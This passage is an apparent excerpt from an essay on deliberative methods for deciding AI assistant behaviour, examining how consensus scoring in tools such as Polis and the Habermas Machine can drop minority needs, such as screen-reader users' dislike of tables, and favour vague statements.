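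Critics also question the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. The more practical objection for a team studying an assistant is that the team may not need a single statement. A legislature has to set one voting age, but an assistant can ask one user before every change and work without interrupting another.

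In 2026, *Habermolt* made a different criticism, that human attention limits how far the method can grow. A machine can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposed AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. A representative would save its user time, but it can argue only for needs that she has told it about or that it has inferred. If she has never mentioned that her figures must stay the same, it may agree to change them.

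### What happens to minority needs

Group-aware consensus protects a minority from a hostile majority only if the minority votes differently enough to form its own group. That group can then block a statement, because any statement that one group rejects scores low. But a minority with an unmet need usually wants others to vote for something, and the power to block statements doesn't win it those votes.

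Suppose 20 of 1,000 participants use a screen reader and want the assistant to avoid tables. They vote like everyone else on facts and politeness, so Polis doesn't put them in a separate group. If there are two groups, and 70 per cent of each agree with their statement while the rest pass because it doesn't affect them, the statement scores $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. The cut-off of 0.723 would exclude it even though nobody voted against it. The score also depends on the number of groups. If 85 per cent of every group agree, a statement scores 0.72 with two groups but 0.44 with five.

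Some minority needs do survive deliberation, as the principle about disabilities shows. Most people understand why an assistant should be accessible. They are less likely to know why a table is a problem, and a trainer wouldn't learn to avoid one from the general principle. Konya and colleagues' requirement of support in every segment is similarly limited, because it protects only the segments researchers thought to list. Theirs covered age, religion, income and several other traits, but not disability.

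Tessler and colleagues, who designed the Habermas Machine, reply that developers can change the rule that combines people's preferences, for example to give minorities more weight. They tried a rule that considered only the person who disagreed most in an earlier version. In the tested version, the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave minority views more weight than that.

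That helps only if someone in the group has the need. If 6,000 people met in groups of six, a need shared by one person in a hundred could come up in only about 59 of the 1,000 groups. The need could then disappear when someone combines the 1,000 statements.

The most interesting reply comes from Klingefjord and colleagues, who argue that judgments of wisdom can help people with relevant experience prevail. In the abortion scenario, 60 participants said they had considered or had an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank results as more people took part, but fell slightly in a plain count of votes. This is encouraging, but it is one value in one scenario, and about 13 of the 60 had expressed it.

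A simpler remedy is to ask voters whether they would mind if the assistant did something for the people who need it, instead of whether it should do so for everyone. Hardly anyone would object to the assistant avoiding tables for screen reader users. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that communities should be able to customise AI systems, with many centres of oversight instead of one. People would still have to decide together on cases where one user's wish can harm someone else, such as a request to mislead a company's board.

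### Vague agreement and unspoken needs

Ranking statements by agreement favours vague ones, because people can agree with the same words for different reasons. The American students and Indian professionals who tested a history tutor could all have voted for an "unbiased" assistant, although they worried about different biases. Huang and colleagues found little disagreement in their study and hope this means public input can overcome partisan divisions, but it may mostly show that the statements were general. Two of the more specific political statements, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other the reverse, failed because the groups didn't agree on them.

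Huang and colleagues accept that people may support a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, letting them discuss their views, and having them judge particular cases. Konya and colleagues address the problem by keeping the goals broad and making the rules precise. This works when there are recognised experts, as in mental health, but it is harder to identify an expert on whether a letter still sounds like the fundraiser who wrote it.

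A person who only votes may never put a tacit need into words. Someone has to write "leave quotations alone" before thousands of others can agree with it, and on Polis that person gets no follow-up questions. Participants in the Anthropic project had to read at least 30 general rules before they could write their own, which probably encouraged them to write general rules too.

Moats and Ganguly argue that developers can care about a few people and still reach many. They describe a proposal from one of OpenAI's teams in which many small, local discussions feed into larger ones. For an editing assistant, interviews and focus groups could supply the statements, each with two versions of a letter to show what it means in practice. For the nurse's complaint, voters would see a patient's sentence before and after the assistant corrected it, so they could see what they were agreeing to.
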